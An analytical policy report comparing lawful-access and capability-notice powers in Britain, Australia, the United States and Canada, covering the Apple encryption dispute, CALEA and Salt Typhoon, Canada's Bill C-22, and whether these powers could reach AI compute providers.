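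The press account is probably right in outline. Several newspapers reported it from different sources in two countries, and it is consistent with both the withdrawal of the setting and the dismissal of the first claim. What Apple would have to build is much less certain, because those who have seen the notice cannot lawfully describe it.

It is unclear even whether Apple has complied. Martin writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the setting for British users. This is plausible if the notice covers only UK users and only the ten kinds of data that the setting protected. The withdrawal would not satisfy the worldwide notice that the press described, since Apple's customers elsewhere can still use the setting.

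Removing the setting would also not be enough to comply with a notice covering everything on iCloud, because Apple still has no keys to the other fifteen kinds of data. Apple's second claim is also some reason to doubt that the removal was enough, because a company that had already done everything the notice required would have less to gain by suing. However, Apple may be suing to get the setting back.

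### The government, Apple and the campaign groups

The government defends the notice by comparing it with an ordinary search. After the ruling, its spokesperson said that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, car or parcels, and that "the online world is no different". The spokesperson added that the government never has direct access to a company's systems or data, and that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

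The point about boardrooms is serious. When Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, it decided by itself that the police would lose access to evidence they could previously get with a warrant. No legislature voted on that decision, which could affect murder investigations as well as fraud cases.

The comparison with a house search is weaker because a search warrant lets the police into only one home, whereas withdrawing the setting affected everyone in the UK who used it or might have wanted to. By the time a warrant is issued for a particular person's data, Apple has already weakened the protection of everyone else's.

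The government says Apple need only maintain its ability to help. That is a fair description for customers who never turned the setting on, but for those who had, Apple would have to restore an ability it had given up.

Apple says little about the notice itself because of the secrecy rules. It says publicly that it will not build a back door and that its UK customers need the withdrawn setting because data breaches are increasing. The argument about breaches is good, since a thief who stole the keys from Apple's servers could read data under standard protection but not data under that setting.

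Liberty (2026) argues that a back door endangers a wide range of information, including bank details, health records, private conversations and photos, and not only the data of suspects. Privacy International's complaint is broader than Apple's because it disputes the lawfulness, necessity and secrecy of the whole system of capability notices. It therefore does not depend on what one notice requires, which helped the campaign groups' case survive the dismissal of Apple's in October 2025.

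### What a single order can do

A notice is targeted only in the sense that the government picks the company it binds, and that company may serve millions of people. Most of the estimated 40 million iCloud users in the UK probably never turned on Advanced Data Protection, because it was optional, but all of them lost the choice.

Ministers who give such a notice make a decision much like a general rule about the security of cloud storage, but without the public debate that a general rule would get. Unlike a general rule, the notice does not bind other storage companies, so customers who want end-to-end encrypted backups can move to one of them. Those most likely to move include journalists, companies with trade secrets, and criminals who have read about the notice.

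Governments also cannot assume that a company will build what they want. Apple had at least three options:

- build a way into data that its customers had locked
- withdraw the setting and go back to holding the keys
- refuse, and wait for the government to seek an injunction.

Withdrawing the setting was probably the easiest option for Apple. It did not have to design anything new, and it could keep its promise never to build a back door while still offering the setting in other markets. The government regained access to some data but did not get a tool that could bypass the setting for a particular suspect while leaving it on for everyone else.

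For UK customers, however, withdrawal may be worse than a carefully built tool would have been. Standard protection gives Apple the keys to all their backups and photos, whether or not the police are interested in them. But security engineers would reasonably worry that such a tool could leak and expose customers in every country, whereas withdrawal limits the damage to the UK.

This option is easier for some products than others. Apple could remove an optional setting in one country with little effect on the rest of iCloud. WhatsApp would find this much harder because end-to-end encryption is built into the whole service. It might have to choose between redesigning the service and leaving the UK.

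The dispute also shows that an order with effects abroad can draw in another government, even though the minister does not have to consult it. Within three weeks of the first report, the US President, the Vice President and the Director of National Intelligence had all publicly criticised either the notice or Britain's broader treatment of American technology companies.

American pressure seems to have stopped the notice when the legal safeguards had not. If the press reports are right, the Home Secretary considered a worldwide notice proportionate and a Judicial Commissioner approved that decision. The government dropped the notice after months of talks with Washington. Apple's court case may have contributed, but the officials quoted by the Financial Times in July 2025 were worried about the Vice President rather than the Tribunal.

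Other countries would find this hard to copy. The United States is Britain's closest intelligence partner and Apple's home country, and it has far more influence over the UK than most governments whose citizens use iCloud. A smaller country's objection to the same notice might have had no effect.

Narrowing the notice seems to have ended most of the dispute between the two governments, but not the one with Apple. The US administration had less reason to object once the notice reportedly covered only UK users, but Apple still could not offer the setting in the UK.

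### Australia's figures

Australia's annual reports make it possible to see how often the police use the industry assistance powers. The Department of Home Affairs gives these figures for the two years to June 2025:

| Agency | Requests, 2023–24 | Requests, 2024–25 | Assistance notices, 2023–24 | Assistance notices, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Police | 47 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
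| Australian Federal Police | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Victoria Police | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Australia Police | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South Australia Police | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** | **58** | **2** | **0** |

Australia issued no capability notices in either year. The best evidence for the whole period since 2018 comes from Andrew Warnes, an official at the Department of Home Affairs. He told a Canadian Senate committee on 23 November 2026 that Australia had never issued a technical capability notice (Bronskill, 2026, *Australian ‘lawful access’ system relies on co-operation, official tells senators*).

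The published count leaves out the intelligence agencies, so ASIO, the domestic intelligence service, could have given several assistance notices in 2024–25 and the table would still show zero.

Warnes's statement covers more than the published figures because "never", taken literally, includes capability notices for ASIO. A senior official is unlikely to have said it carelessly to a foreign parliament, but the statement comes from a news agency's summary of his evidence and cannot be confirmed from the annual reports.

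New South Wales Police made about three-quarters of the requests in both years. The forces in Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory made none, although they have the same powers. A change of practice by New South Wales Police could therefore halve the national total.

The requests mostly concerned serious crimes. Of the 58 in 2024–25, 23 related to homicide, 11 to illegal drugs and 7 to sexual assault. Only two related to terrorism, and both came from the federal police, who made four requests that year.

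Australian agencies use other surveillance powers far more often than they use industry assistance. In 2024–25, judges and tribunal members issued 2,726 interception warrants, or about 47 for every request for industry assistance. Agencies also authorised access to existing communications records 364,868 times.

### Why there are no capability notices

Warnes told the senators that 99 per cent of the "notices" issued under the Australian framework had been voluntary, meaning they were requests. This is close to the annual figures, which show that 118 of the 120 requests and notices in the two years to June 2025, or just over 98 per cent, were voluntary.

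Warnes presented this as evidence of cooperation. But a company that receives a request knows that the agency may be able to compel it if it refuses. It may prefer to agree and keep some influence over how it helps, especially since complying with a request protects it from civil lawsuits. The compulsory powers could therefore be very effective even if agencies never use them.

The figures cannot show how strong this pressure is, because the annual report gives the total number of requests but not how many were refused or how many were for a new capability. If companies often refused and the agencies then gave up, the threat of compulsion would be weak. If companies almost always agreed, they might be responding to the threat or might simply want to help with a murder investigation.

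The federal police are an exception. In 2023–24, they gave two assistance notices and made no requests, and the following year they made four requests and gave no notices. They do not appear to regularly request help before compelling it, although two notices are too few to prove much. Some companies may prefer a compulsory notice because they can tell a customer or a foreign regulator that they had no choice.

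The procedure gives agencies another reason to request help voluntarily. A state police force must have the federal police commissioner review an assistance notice before giving it, which may partly explain why both notices came from the federal police. A capability notice takes even longer, since it needs approval from two ministers and normally at least 28 days of consultation. If a company is willing to build something voluntarily, a police force gains little by going through this process.

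The police may also seldom need new capabilities. Australian law already requires phone and internet carriers to make their services interceptable and to keep certain records, so the police do not need notices for those things. In 2024–25, they also began using international production orders, which let Australian agencies demand data from American companies under an agreement between the two countries. Judges and tribunal members issued 105 of these orders in the first year, nearly twice the number of requests for industry assistance.

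These orders do not help when a company cannot read its customers' data, which is when the police would most want a new capability. But Australian law prohibits most of what they would want to demand, including new ways of removing encryption, so the police may have a considerable need that the power does not let them meet.

The ban on new decryption capabilities probably explains why Australia has had no equivalent of the Apple dispute. It is less likely to explain why Australia has had no capability notices at all, because a notice could still, for example, make a company develop software that sorts and exports records it can already read.

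On the present evidence, a combination of the three explanations seems more likely than a single cause. General duties on carriers reduce the need for notices, and the ban rules out many of the most controversial demands. Companies may then agree to most of what is left because it does little harm to their customers.

Warnes said that communications data obtained under the Australian framework had helped to identify previously unknown child victims of alleged sexual offences and to uncover corrupt relationships involving elected officials. Those are important benefits, but they do not show that the police need a power to order new capabilities, since no company had received such an order.

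His evidence mattered in Canada because the senators were considering Bill C-22, a "lawful access" bill that would give the police and intelligence agencies new powers. They passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December 2026 and returned it to the House of Commons, according to *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026). Before that, they voted 49 to 13 against an amendment that would have stopped the government from using one part of the bill to make providers decrypt information or weaken electronic protection.

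The rejected amendment was stricter than Australian law, which lets the authorities order a company to remove encryption that it can already remove. But senators who took Warnes's evidence as a sign that lawful access can work through cooperation should have considered that Australian companies cooperate while the ban on new decryption capabilities protects them. The companies might be less willing to help if the authorities could next ask them for a way around their own encryption.

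The lack of capability notices also means nobody has seen how Australia's safeguards work on a real one. The Attorney-General might have proposed a notice and dropped it after the expert panel objected, or after the company agreed to do the work voluntarily. Neither case would appear in the annual figures, which count only the notices the Attorney-General gives.

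## CALEA and systems that mix general duties with targeted orders

Australia has managed without using capability notices partly because its phone and internet carriers already have a general duty to make their services interceptable. The United States relies on a general duty alone. CALEA gives no minister or agency the power to order one carrier to build a special capability, so its effect depends on what it requires of all carriers and which companies count as carriers. Australia allows notices in addition to its general duty, and a bill before Canada's Parliament would provide for general duties and individual orders in the same Act.

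### What every American carrier must be able to do

Section 103 of CALEA lists four capabilities. When the authorities have a court order or other lawful authorisation, a carrier must be able to:

- isolate one customer's communications and let the authorities intercept them as they happen, without picking up anybody else's
- isolate the call-identifying information reasonably available to it, such as the numbers a customer dials
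- deliver both in a form that the authorities can send on to their own premises
- do this unobtrusively, while protecting other customers' privacy and the secrecy of the interception.

CALEA sets out what carriers must be able to do and leaves the method to them. For example, a suspect could once defeat a tap on her line by forwarding her calls to another number. The carrier must now be able to intercept those calls, but it can use the exchange's own software, separate equipment or a contractor.

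The British list includes many of the same obligations, but a minister can tailor a notice to the company that receives it. CALEA requires the same four capabilities of both a national mobile network and a rural phone company with 2,000 customers. It has no exemption for small carriers, although the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, can exempt a class of carriers by rule.

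### Which companies count as carriers

CALEA defines a telecommunications carrier as a company that transmits or switches communications for the public for a fee, including a mobile phone company. The FCC can add other transmission and switching services if they replace a substantial part of local telephone service and covering them is in the public interest.

Congress excluded "information services", which let customers store, process or retrieve information over a network. Geist, a Canadian law professor, points out that the statutory definition includes electronic messaging services. WhatsApp therefore has no duty under CALEA to make its messages interceptable. Apple's iCloud almost certainly falls within the exclusion too, since customers use it to store and retrieve their own data. The FBI could not have used CALEA to make the demand that the British government made of Apple.

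In 2005, the FCC extended CALEA to companies that provide broadband access over their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary phone network. The Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration had asked it to do so. The FCC reasoned that broadband had replaced dial-up connections over local phone lines. The companies had until May 2007 to comply.

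Universities, technology companies and civil liberties groups challenged the decision. They argued that broadband was an information service, as the FCC itself had classified it under a different statute. In 2006 a federal appeals court upheld the extension by two votes to one, accepting that broadband could be classified differently under the two statutes.

The extension still left a large gap, because CALEA places no duty on the maker of a calling app that never connects to the phone network. The callers' broadband company must be able to copy the data passing over its lines, but if the app encrypts the call, the FBI receives data it cannot read.

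A general duty can therefore become outdated, while a power to give notices may not. Broadband came under CALEA only after eleven years, the duty took nearly two more to take effect, and messaging is still not covered. A British minister can give a notice to a new messaging service as soon as it starts operating, or even before. However, the FCC made its change in public, and the companies had a court ruling on it within a year.

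### No power over designs

Under CALEA, law enforcement agencies cannot require a specific design for a carrier's equipment or services, and they cannot stop a carrier from adopting a new service or feature. The House Judiciary Committee explained in 1994 that a carrier could launch a new service even if it could not reasonably make that service interceptable. This is nearly the opposite of Britain's standstill duty, which can delay a change during a review.

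Industry bodies write technical standards for meeting the four requirements, and the law treats a carrier that follows a published standard as compliant. The FBI complained that the first standard, from 1997, left out capabilities it needed. The FCC ordered most of them added, but an appeals court struck down some of those additions in 2000.

CALEA requires a carrier to decrypt a customer's communications only if the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment installed by the start of 1995, but carriers generally pay to make newer equipment comply.

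If a carrier does not comply, the Attorney General can ask a federal court for an order. The court can issue one only if it finds that the authorities have no reasonable alternative, such as another carrier's equipment, and that compliance is reasonably achievable with available technology or would have been if the carrier had acted in time. The court can then fine the carrier up to $10,000 a day. The FCC decided in 2006 that it could also take enforcement action.

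CALEA therefore also leads to a decision about one company, but only when there is a dispute, and the judge hears from the carrier before deciding. In Britain, a judge reviews every notice but need not hear from the company. The American approach protects carriers better against unreasonable demands but protects their customers less, because no judge considers whether a particular carrier needs the capability.

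### Salt Typhoon

An industry-wide duty also puts an interception system in every carrier's network, where intruders can look for it. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American carriers and may have reached the carriers' systems for court-authorised wiretaps. By the end of that year the White House said nine American telecoms companies had been affected. AT&T and Verizon both confirmed that the hackers had targeted them.

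In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records in bulk and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information about surveillance requests that American authorities had made under court orders.

The theft of surveillance requests is the harm most closely connected with CALEA. A foreign intelligence service that knows whose phones the FBI is tapping can work out which of its agents are under suspicion and warn them.

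CALEA's wiretap systems seem to have made an already serious breach worse, without being its main cause. The agencies did not identify these systems as the point of entry, and a joint advisory from the United States and its allies in August 2025 described hackers exploiting known flaws in ordinary network equipment such as routers. Carriers also keep call records for billing and running their networks, so the hackers could have stolen those even if Congress had never passed CALEA.

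A notice to a single carrier would create the same sort of risk at that carrier, but a general duty creates more targets. It makes a small carrier maintain an interception system even if it receives only one wiretap order in ten years, and that carrier may have no network security specialist. Shared standards can also help an attacker who understands one carrier's system to understand another's.

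Standardisation can improve security too. Canada's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, the Communications Security Establishment, expected Bill C-22 to do so by replacing ad hoc and voluntary arrangements with standard ones, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2026). Officials prepared the notes for the minister responsible for the bill. The agency's view is plausible if every carrier would otherwise improvise its own system, and if a regulator makes carriers secure the standard one properly. American carriers had common standards for decades, but the rules on securing their networks were limited.

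### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

Section 105 of CALEA requires a carrier to ensure that interceptions on its switching premises can begin only with lawful authorisation and the active involvement of one of its employees. In January 2025, in response to Salt Typhoon, the FCC issued a ruling, effective immediately, that this section also requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception.

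The FCC thought a carrier was unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also proposed rules that would have required a wide range of communications companies to draw up plans for managing cybersecurity risks and certify every year that they had done so.

In November 2025 the FCC, under a new chairman and majority, voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposed rules, saying that the January decision had misread the statute and would not have worked. The majority preferred to rely on the carriers' voluntary commitments, which included faster fixes for known flaws, tighter access controls and more sharing of threat information. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, objecting that this left the country without enforceable standards after a major breach.

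The majority had a reasonable legal argument, because section 105 refers only to interceptions on a carrier's switching premises. But an intruder can reach the interception system through the rest of the network, so the narrow reading leaves out much of what a carrier has to protect. The reversal left section 105 in force, along with older FCC rules that require carriers to keep records of interceptions and file their security procedures. It removed the broader duty to secure the network, so much of the security around the access that carriers were required to build for the authorities depended on voluntary commitments.

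A country that copies CALEA could avoid this by stating the security duty plainly in the statute. Britain's rules on notices already include some security requirements.

### Australia's general duty and who pays for it

Chapter 5 of Australia's Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 requires carriers and internet providers to develop, install and maintain the ability to intercept communications on their networks. Under section 207 they must pay for it themselves, according to *Telcos and law enforcement* (2025), a yearly report from the communications regulator, ACMA. The companies ACMA surveyed put the cost at about A$26.1 million in 2024–25.

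That is roughly A$9,600 for each of the 2,726 interception warrants issued that year. The true figure is probably higher, because ACMA has surveyed fewer companies about this cost since 2022–23. Most of the money presumably goes on keeping the systems ready, so halving the number of warrants would not halve the cost.

Australian carriers bear only some of the costs. When an agency asks a carrier for help in a particular case, the carrier should neither profit from helping nor bear the cost. Australia also requires carriers to keep certain records about communications for at least two years. Complying cost them A$37.1 million in 2024–25, and they recovered A$18.7 million from criminal law enforcement agencies for answering requests. Only about 5 per cent of the companies recovered anything, because most of the costs fall on a few large ones.

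Capability notices would add to these duties. Australian carriers pay for the capabilities that Parliament expects of all of them, while the government normally pays for anything unusual it wants from one company. This division is sensible because having to pay for a notice alone would put a company at a disadvantage to its rivals, whereas a cost that every carrier bears does not.

A notice cannot make a service interceptable, so the government would have to ask Parliament to give messaging companies the same interception duty as carriers.

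### The two routes in Canada's Bill C-22

Canada has neither a modern general duty nor a power to give notices. According to the Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2026), the country relies on a 1995 licence condition that covers only voice telephony. Other companies that help build access do so voluntarily, under contracts that the authorities negotiate individually, much as American police did before CALEA.

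Public Safety Canada gives the example of a missing 16-year-old girl who made an emergency call after ten days. The phone company could identify the tower that carried the call but not the phone's last known location, because no law required it to have that capability. The case is a better argument for a general duty than for individual orders, since the police cannot know in advance which network a missing child will use.

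The government introduced Bill C-22 on 12 March 2026, and the House of Commons passed it on 18 June, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (2026). Part 2 contains the capability duties. As under the laws in the other three countries, the police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) must still obtain a warrant or similar authority under other legislation.

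| | Regulations for core providers | Ministerial orders |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies | Every company in a class that cabinet lists | An individual company, whether or not it is a core provider |
| Who decides | Cabinet | The Minister of Public Safety |
| Independent approval | None | The Intelligence Commissioner |
| Duration | Until cabinet changes the regulations | Up to two years |
| Secrecy | The rules are public | The company generally cannot reveal the order |
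| Compensation for building it | The bill provides none | The minister may award some |

Under Canada's Bill C-22, cabinet can define classes of core provider by type of company, technology, service or number of subscribers. The Government of Canada expects the classes to include traditional phone companies and satellite providers, each with its own requirements. A rural phone company could therefore have lighter duties than a national network, an option CALEA does not offer. A core provider can also ask the minister for more time to meet a requirement. The requirement does not apply to that provider while the minister considers the request, as the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's comparison of C-22 with an earlier bill shows (PACC, 2026).

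Core providers might also have to retain metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, for up to six months. The bill excludes the content of communications, web-browsing history and social media activity. The retention duty differs from a standing capability because providers would record information about all their customers before the police suspected any of them.

A ministerial order is the closest Canadian equivalent of a capability notice. Before making one, the minister must let the company make representations and must consider the order's benefits, feasibility and cost, and its effects on users, privacy and cybersecurity. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, then has 30 days to review the decision, unless the minister and the Commissioner agree on a different period. The company can apply to the Federal Court for judicial review after giving the minister 15 days' notice.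 A company that disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to C$250,000 a day.

As introduced, the bill let the minister extend an order without going back to the Intelligence Commissioner. The House of Commons' June amendments, set out in *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026), appear to have removed that power when they added the two-year limit. They also require the minister to send each approved order to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog.

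Canada would separate its two powers much less strictly than Australia does. A ministerial order can contain anything that the regulations for core providers can. If cabinet left messaging apps out of the core classes, the minister could still impose the same duties on one app by secret order.

The order could go to almost any company with an online service. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) warns that the definition of an electronic service provider can include small developers and open-source projects as well as firms like Apple and Bell. The government describes the orders as a way to spare whole sectors from duties that only a few companies need. That is a fair argument for keeping the core classes narrow, but relying on individual orders makes the safeguards on them more important.

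### Canada's systemic vulnerability exception

A company does not have to comply with a regulation or order that would make it introduce a systemic vulnerability or stop it from fixing one. Public Safety Canada compares this with Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses. The department expects companies to assess for themselves whether the exception applies, since they know their own systems. A company that gets this wrong could face daily penalties, so a cautious one might comply with a demand it could lawfully refuse.

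In the March version, a vulnerability was systemic if it created a "substantial risk" that someone without authority could access secure information. The Commons lowered this threshold to a "credible risk", which helps companies, but required the risk to have a basis in recognised international technical standards. It also excluded risks that affect only people already subject to a warrant or similar authority.

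The Commons added a separate clause on decryption that closely resembles CALEA's. A company need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the company provided the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. Geist notes that the clause protects a wider range of companies than CALEA's because the bill covers more of them. Congress left messaging services out of CALEA, while Canada would include them in its bill but limit what they have to decrypt.

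Lyn and colleagues think the clause may protect end-to-end encryption but does little for the encryption that secures ordinary web browsing. The company at the other end of a web connection normally holds a key, so the clause would not excuse it from decrypting the traffic. They argue the bill could therefore allow requirements that expose the full content of people's visits to websites. The systemic vulnerability exception might still block such a requirement, but the company would have to show a credible risk to people outside the investigation.

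### The Senate's amendments

The Senate's national security committee voted on 19 amendments in late November 2026 and adopted 11. The government supported eight of them, according to Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*. The other three passed over the objections of the bill's sponsor:

- Cabinet and the minister must be satisfied that each obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate (10 votes to 2).
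- A risk no longer needs a basis in international technical standards to count as a systemic vulnerability, and the definition now covers the alteration of data as well as access to it (8 to 5).
- The government must report annually on the use of orders for subscriber information, such as a customer's name and address (7 to 6).

Bronskill (2026) reports in *Un comité sénatoriale modifie le projet de loi sur «l'accès légal»* that other amendments recognise the cybersecurity risks of weakening encryption and create a way for the minister to consult technical experts before completing the regulations. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress welcomed both changes but said the bill still had fundamental privacy and security problems.

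The committee refused to limit retention to metadata that companies already collect. Officials wanted companies to keep additional data, including signals between phones and mobile towers, and told senators that the limit "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation". A motion to reopen the question failed on a 6–6 tie.

The Senate voted 58–6 on 3 December, and the House of Commons must now decide whether to accept the changes. The bill cannot become law until both houses agree on the same text. In *Senators vote to rein in the Liberals’ lawful-access bill*, Reevely (2026) had already predicted a confrontation between the two houses.

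The Canadian government opposes the requirement that each obligation be necessary and proportionate. This is hard to reconcile with the commitment in the minister's notes from May that the Intelligence Commissioner would check whether each order was "reasonable and proportionate". British ministers must already apply both tests before giving a notice. The requirement would matter most for Canada's regulations, which can bind a whole class of companies without the Commissioner's approval.

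## Whether existing notice powers reach AI compute providers

None of these laws mentions companies that rent out AI chips, so whether a notice could apply to one depends on definitions written for phones and messages. Suppose a company rents out 20,000 chips from a data centre near London, and the government wants it to check who its customers are, report every training run above a certain size, and be able to suspend a job on lawful order.

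The company could probably receive a British notice, and its Australian equivalent could almost certainly receive an Australian one. But notices in both countries exist to help the police and intelligence agencies do work the law already gives them, which rules out most of what this government wants.

### Is a compute provider a telecommunications operator?

Section 261 of the Investigatory Powers Act defines an operator in three steps. A telecommunication system is one that exists "for the purpose of facilitating the transmission of communications" by electrical or electromagnetic energy. A telecommunications service gives people access to such a system and the facilities for using it. An operator is anyone who offers such a service to people in the UK, or who controls or provides a system that is at least partly in the UK or controlled from there.

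The definition of "communication" includes data of any description and signals between machines, not only messages between people, so it covers the training data a customer uploads and the signals that chips exchange as they work. Section 261(12) also covers any service that includes "facilitating the creation, management or storage of communications" that may be sent over a system. A compute provider's customers typically upload a dataset, store it near the chips and download the finished model, so the provider seems to be covered.

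I think most providers would fail if they argued that their data centres exist to calculate and that moving data is incidental. Even if the chips are not a telecommunication system, the network that connects customers to them is, and the provider sells access to it. The Act's wording does give the argument some support. A postal service only needs to have carrying post as "one of its main purposes", while a telecommunication system has to exist for "the purpose" of transmission, and Parliament could have used the looser wording for both.

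A landlord that rents out only floor space, power and cooling has a better case for being outside the definition, since its tenants bring their own chips and network. The case is weaker for an AI developer that uses its own data centre in the UK, because controlling a system there is enough to meet the definition, even without outside customers.

A provider whose customers and equipment are all in America probably falls outside the definition. This is a large gap because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out. Many of the training runs that a British government would most want to know about may take place entirely abroad.

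The exemption for operators that serve 10,000 people or fewer is also badly suited to AI. It makes sense for phone companies, because one with few customers has few suspects among them. But a specialist compute provider with only 300 corporate customers might host some of the largest training runs in the country. That provider could be exempt from the interception and hacking obligations, while a web-hosting firm with 50,000 customers and hardly any AI chips would not be.

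### What a British notice could cover

The 2018 list of obligations deals with interception, hacking and communications data. Communications data is the most useful of these for compute oversight, because the Act defines it broadly enough to include much of what a compute provider knows about its customers, including data that identifies a customer and data about a customer's activity at a specific time. A record that one account used 8,000 chips from 3 March to 20 May would probably qualify.

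A notice could therefore require the provider to be able to find such records and hand them over quickly when the police have an authorisation. This would help an investigator who already suspected a particular customer. Nothing on the list expressly requires a company to verify its customers' identities, so the records might contain a false name.

The list does not cover suspending a job. A hacking warrant comes closest, but the Act lets the authorities interfere with equipment to obtain information, and stopping a training run does not provide any.

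### The purpose limit

Ministers can add obligations to the list if Parliament agrees, but they cannot add a duty to report large training runs. Section 253(4) allows an obligation only if it is reasonable for making sure that operators can help with relevant authorisations, and none of these authorisations permits anyone to receive reports of training runs or to suspend a customer's job.

Each notice has to pass the same test, so a minister who wanted the provider to report every large run would have to name a warrant or authorisation that the reports would help carry out.

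The UK government might try using a bulk acquisition warrant, which lets an intelligence agency collect communications data in bulk on national security grounds. If records of chip use count as communications data, GCHQ could in theory obtain them for all of a provider's customers. A technical capability notice could then require the provider to build the system that delivers them. The minister and a Judicial Commissioner would both have to accept that this was necessary and proportionate.

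Such a notice would be a poor basis for AI oversight even if it survived a legal challenge. The reports would go secretly to an intelligence agency, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would have no right to see them. The notice would also not help the government stop a dangerous run.

### National security notices

Section 252 of the Investigatory Powers Act contains a much looser power, the national security notice, which can require a telecommunications operator in the UK to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary in the interests of national security. The Act gives examples, such as helping an intelligence service and dealing with an emergency, but there is no published list of obligations, and the notice does not have to be linked to a warrant.

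On its face, this would let a minister order a British compute provider to maintain the ability to suspend jobs. The Act also treats anything a notice requires as lawful for all purposes, so a customer whose job the provider suspended would struggle to sue.

A national security notice has mostly the same safeguards as a capability notice, but the minister cannot give one to a company outside the UK or use one mainly to make an operator do something that requires a warrant. The minister also has to show that the required steps are necessary for national security. That would be easier to show for stopping a computing job that is designing a biological weapon than for routine identity checks on thousands of ordinary customers.

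A national security notice is probably the only existing British notice that could require a shutdown switch. But the notice would be secret, and Parliament has never voted on a list of what such notices may require of compute providers.

### The same questions in Australia

A compute provider with Australian customers falls easily within section 317C, because the electronic services it covers include any that let people access material, such as data, over the internet. A customer who logs in to collect a trained model is accessing material this way. A corporation that supplies or installs data processing devices for use in Australia may fall into a second category.

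Australia's list of acts is also easier to satisfy than Britain's. Installing software that measures the size of jobs is a listed act, and suspending a job might count as changing the characteristics of a service.

The purpose test is looser as well, because "safeguarding national security" is a permitted purpose by itself. Suppose ASIO learns that a foreign government is using front companies to rent Australian chips and train a model for cyber attacks. The Attorney-General could plausibly order the provider to build a tool that finds jobs from accounts linked to those companies.

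A duty to report every large training run would be much harder to defend. Training a large model is not in itself a crime in Australia, so most reports would cover lawful work by customers whom no agency suspects. A search aimed at suspicious accounts would usually intrude less on them, which counts against the broader duty. An AI regulator also could not ask for a notice, because the power exists only for ASIO, the police and certain commissions.

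| Oversight feature | British capability notice | Australian capability notice |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' identities | Could give the police quick access to customer records, but the list has no express duty to check them | Possible for a specific crime or security threat |
| Reporting every large training run | No, except perhaps through a bulk warrant | Probably disproportionate |
| Suspending a job on lawful order | No | Possible, if an agency has separate legal power to order the suspension |

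### Australia's power to install reporting software

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 allows an order that looks more like a compute notice. Under amendments from 2022, the government can privately declare important infrastructure a "system of national significance". The head of the Department of Home Affairs can then require the operator to report on how its computers are running.

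If the operator is not technically capable of producing the reports, the department can order it to install and maintain software that collects the information and sends it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The department must consult the operator first but does not need a judge's approval. The order can last up to 12 months.

This mechanism is close to ideal for a government that wants to measure training runs, but it has two limits that matter for AI. Whether the Act treats a data centre as critical depends mainly on its customers. The centre must be used wholly or primarily to serve government bodies, or to handle important data for the operators of other critical infrastructure. A huge cluster that one private AI developer rents for a year may meet neither test, though the minister can sometimes declare an individual asset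 critical.

The Act also limits the information itself, which must concern the operation of the computer, exclude personal information, and potentially help officials decide whether to use one of the Act's other powers over the system. The number of chips in use concerns the computer's operation, but those other powers deal with threats to infrastructure, and a training run that leaves the data centre working normally is not such a threat.

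The Act is more useful in an emergency. During a serious incident that affects critical infrastructure, the government can order a company to take or stop a particular action. If an AI system in a Sydney data centre were attacking the power grid, the government could probably order the data centre's operator to switch it off. The government could not use this power to make the operator install a shutdown switch years in advance.

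### Britain's directions to data centres

The UK is close to having a similar emergency power. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and that the Lords are due to take up the bill again on 7 December.

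The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make large data centres essential services, alongside energy and water companies. This would apply to data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. A data centre with 20,000 AI chips would easily pass both thresholds. Measuring capacity in megawatts is a much better way to find important compute providers than counting their customers.

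Part 4 of the bill would let a Secretary of State direct regulated companies to take "necessary and proportionate action" against imminent or live threats to national security, according to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*. The bill as introduced does not require a judge to approve a direction, so this power has a weaker check than a capability notice.

A direction could tell a data centre to isolate machines that hackers had taken over, and perhaps to stop an AI system that was carrying out an attack. Directions are poorly suited to standing oversight features, because the government describes them as a response to a threat that already exists or is imminent. A minister would have trouble identifying such a threat to justify making every large data centre report training runs indefinitely.

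Directions may also be partly secret. In committee, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise directions that the government had redacted for national security reasons. The minister answered "Yes", but Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Spencer reopened the question two weeks later with a point of order.

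The bill would also require data centres and cloud companies generally to notify their regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant cyber incident, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. An AI reporting duty could use much the same process, but the bill's duty would not apply to a successful training run because it covers only incidents.

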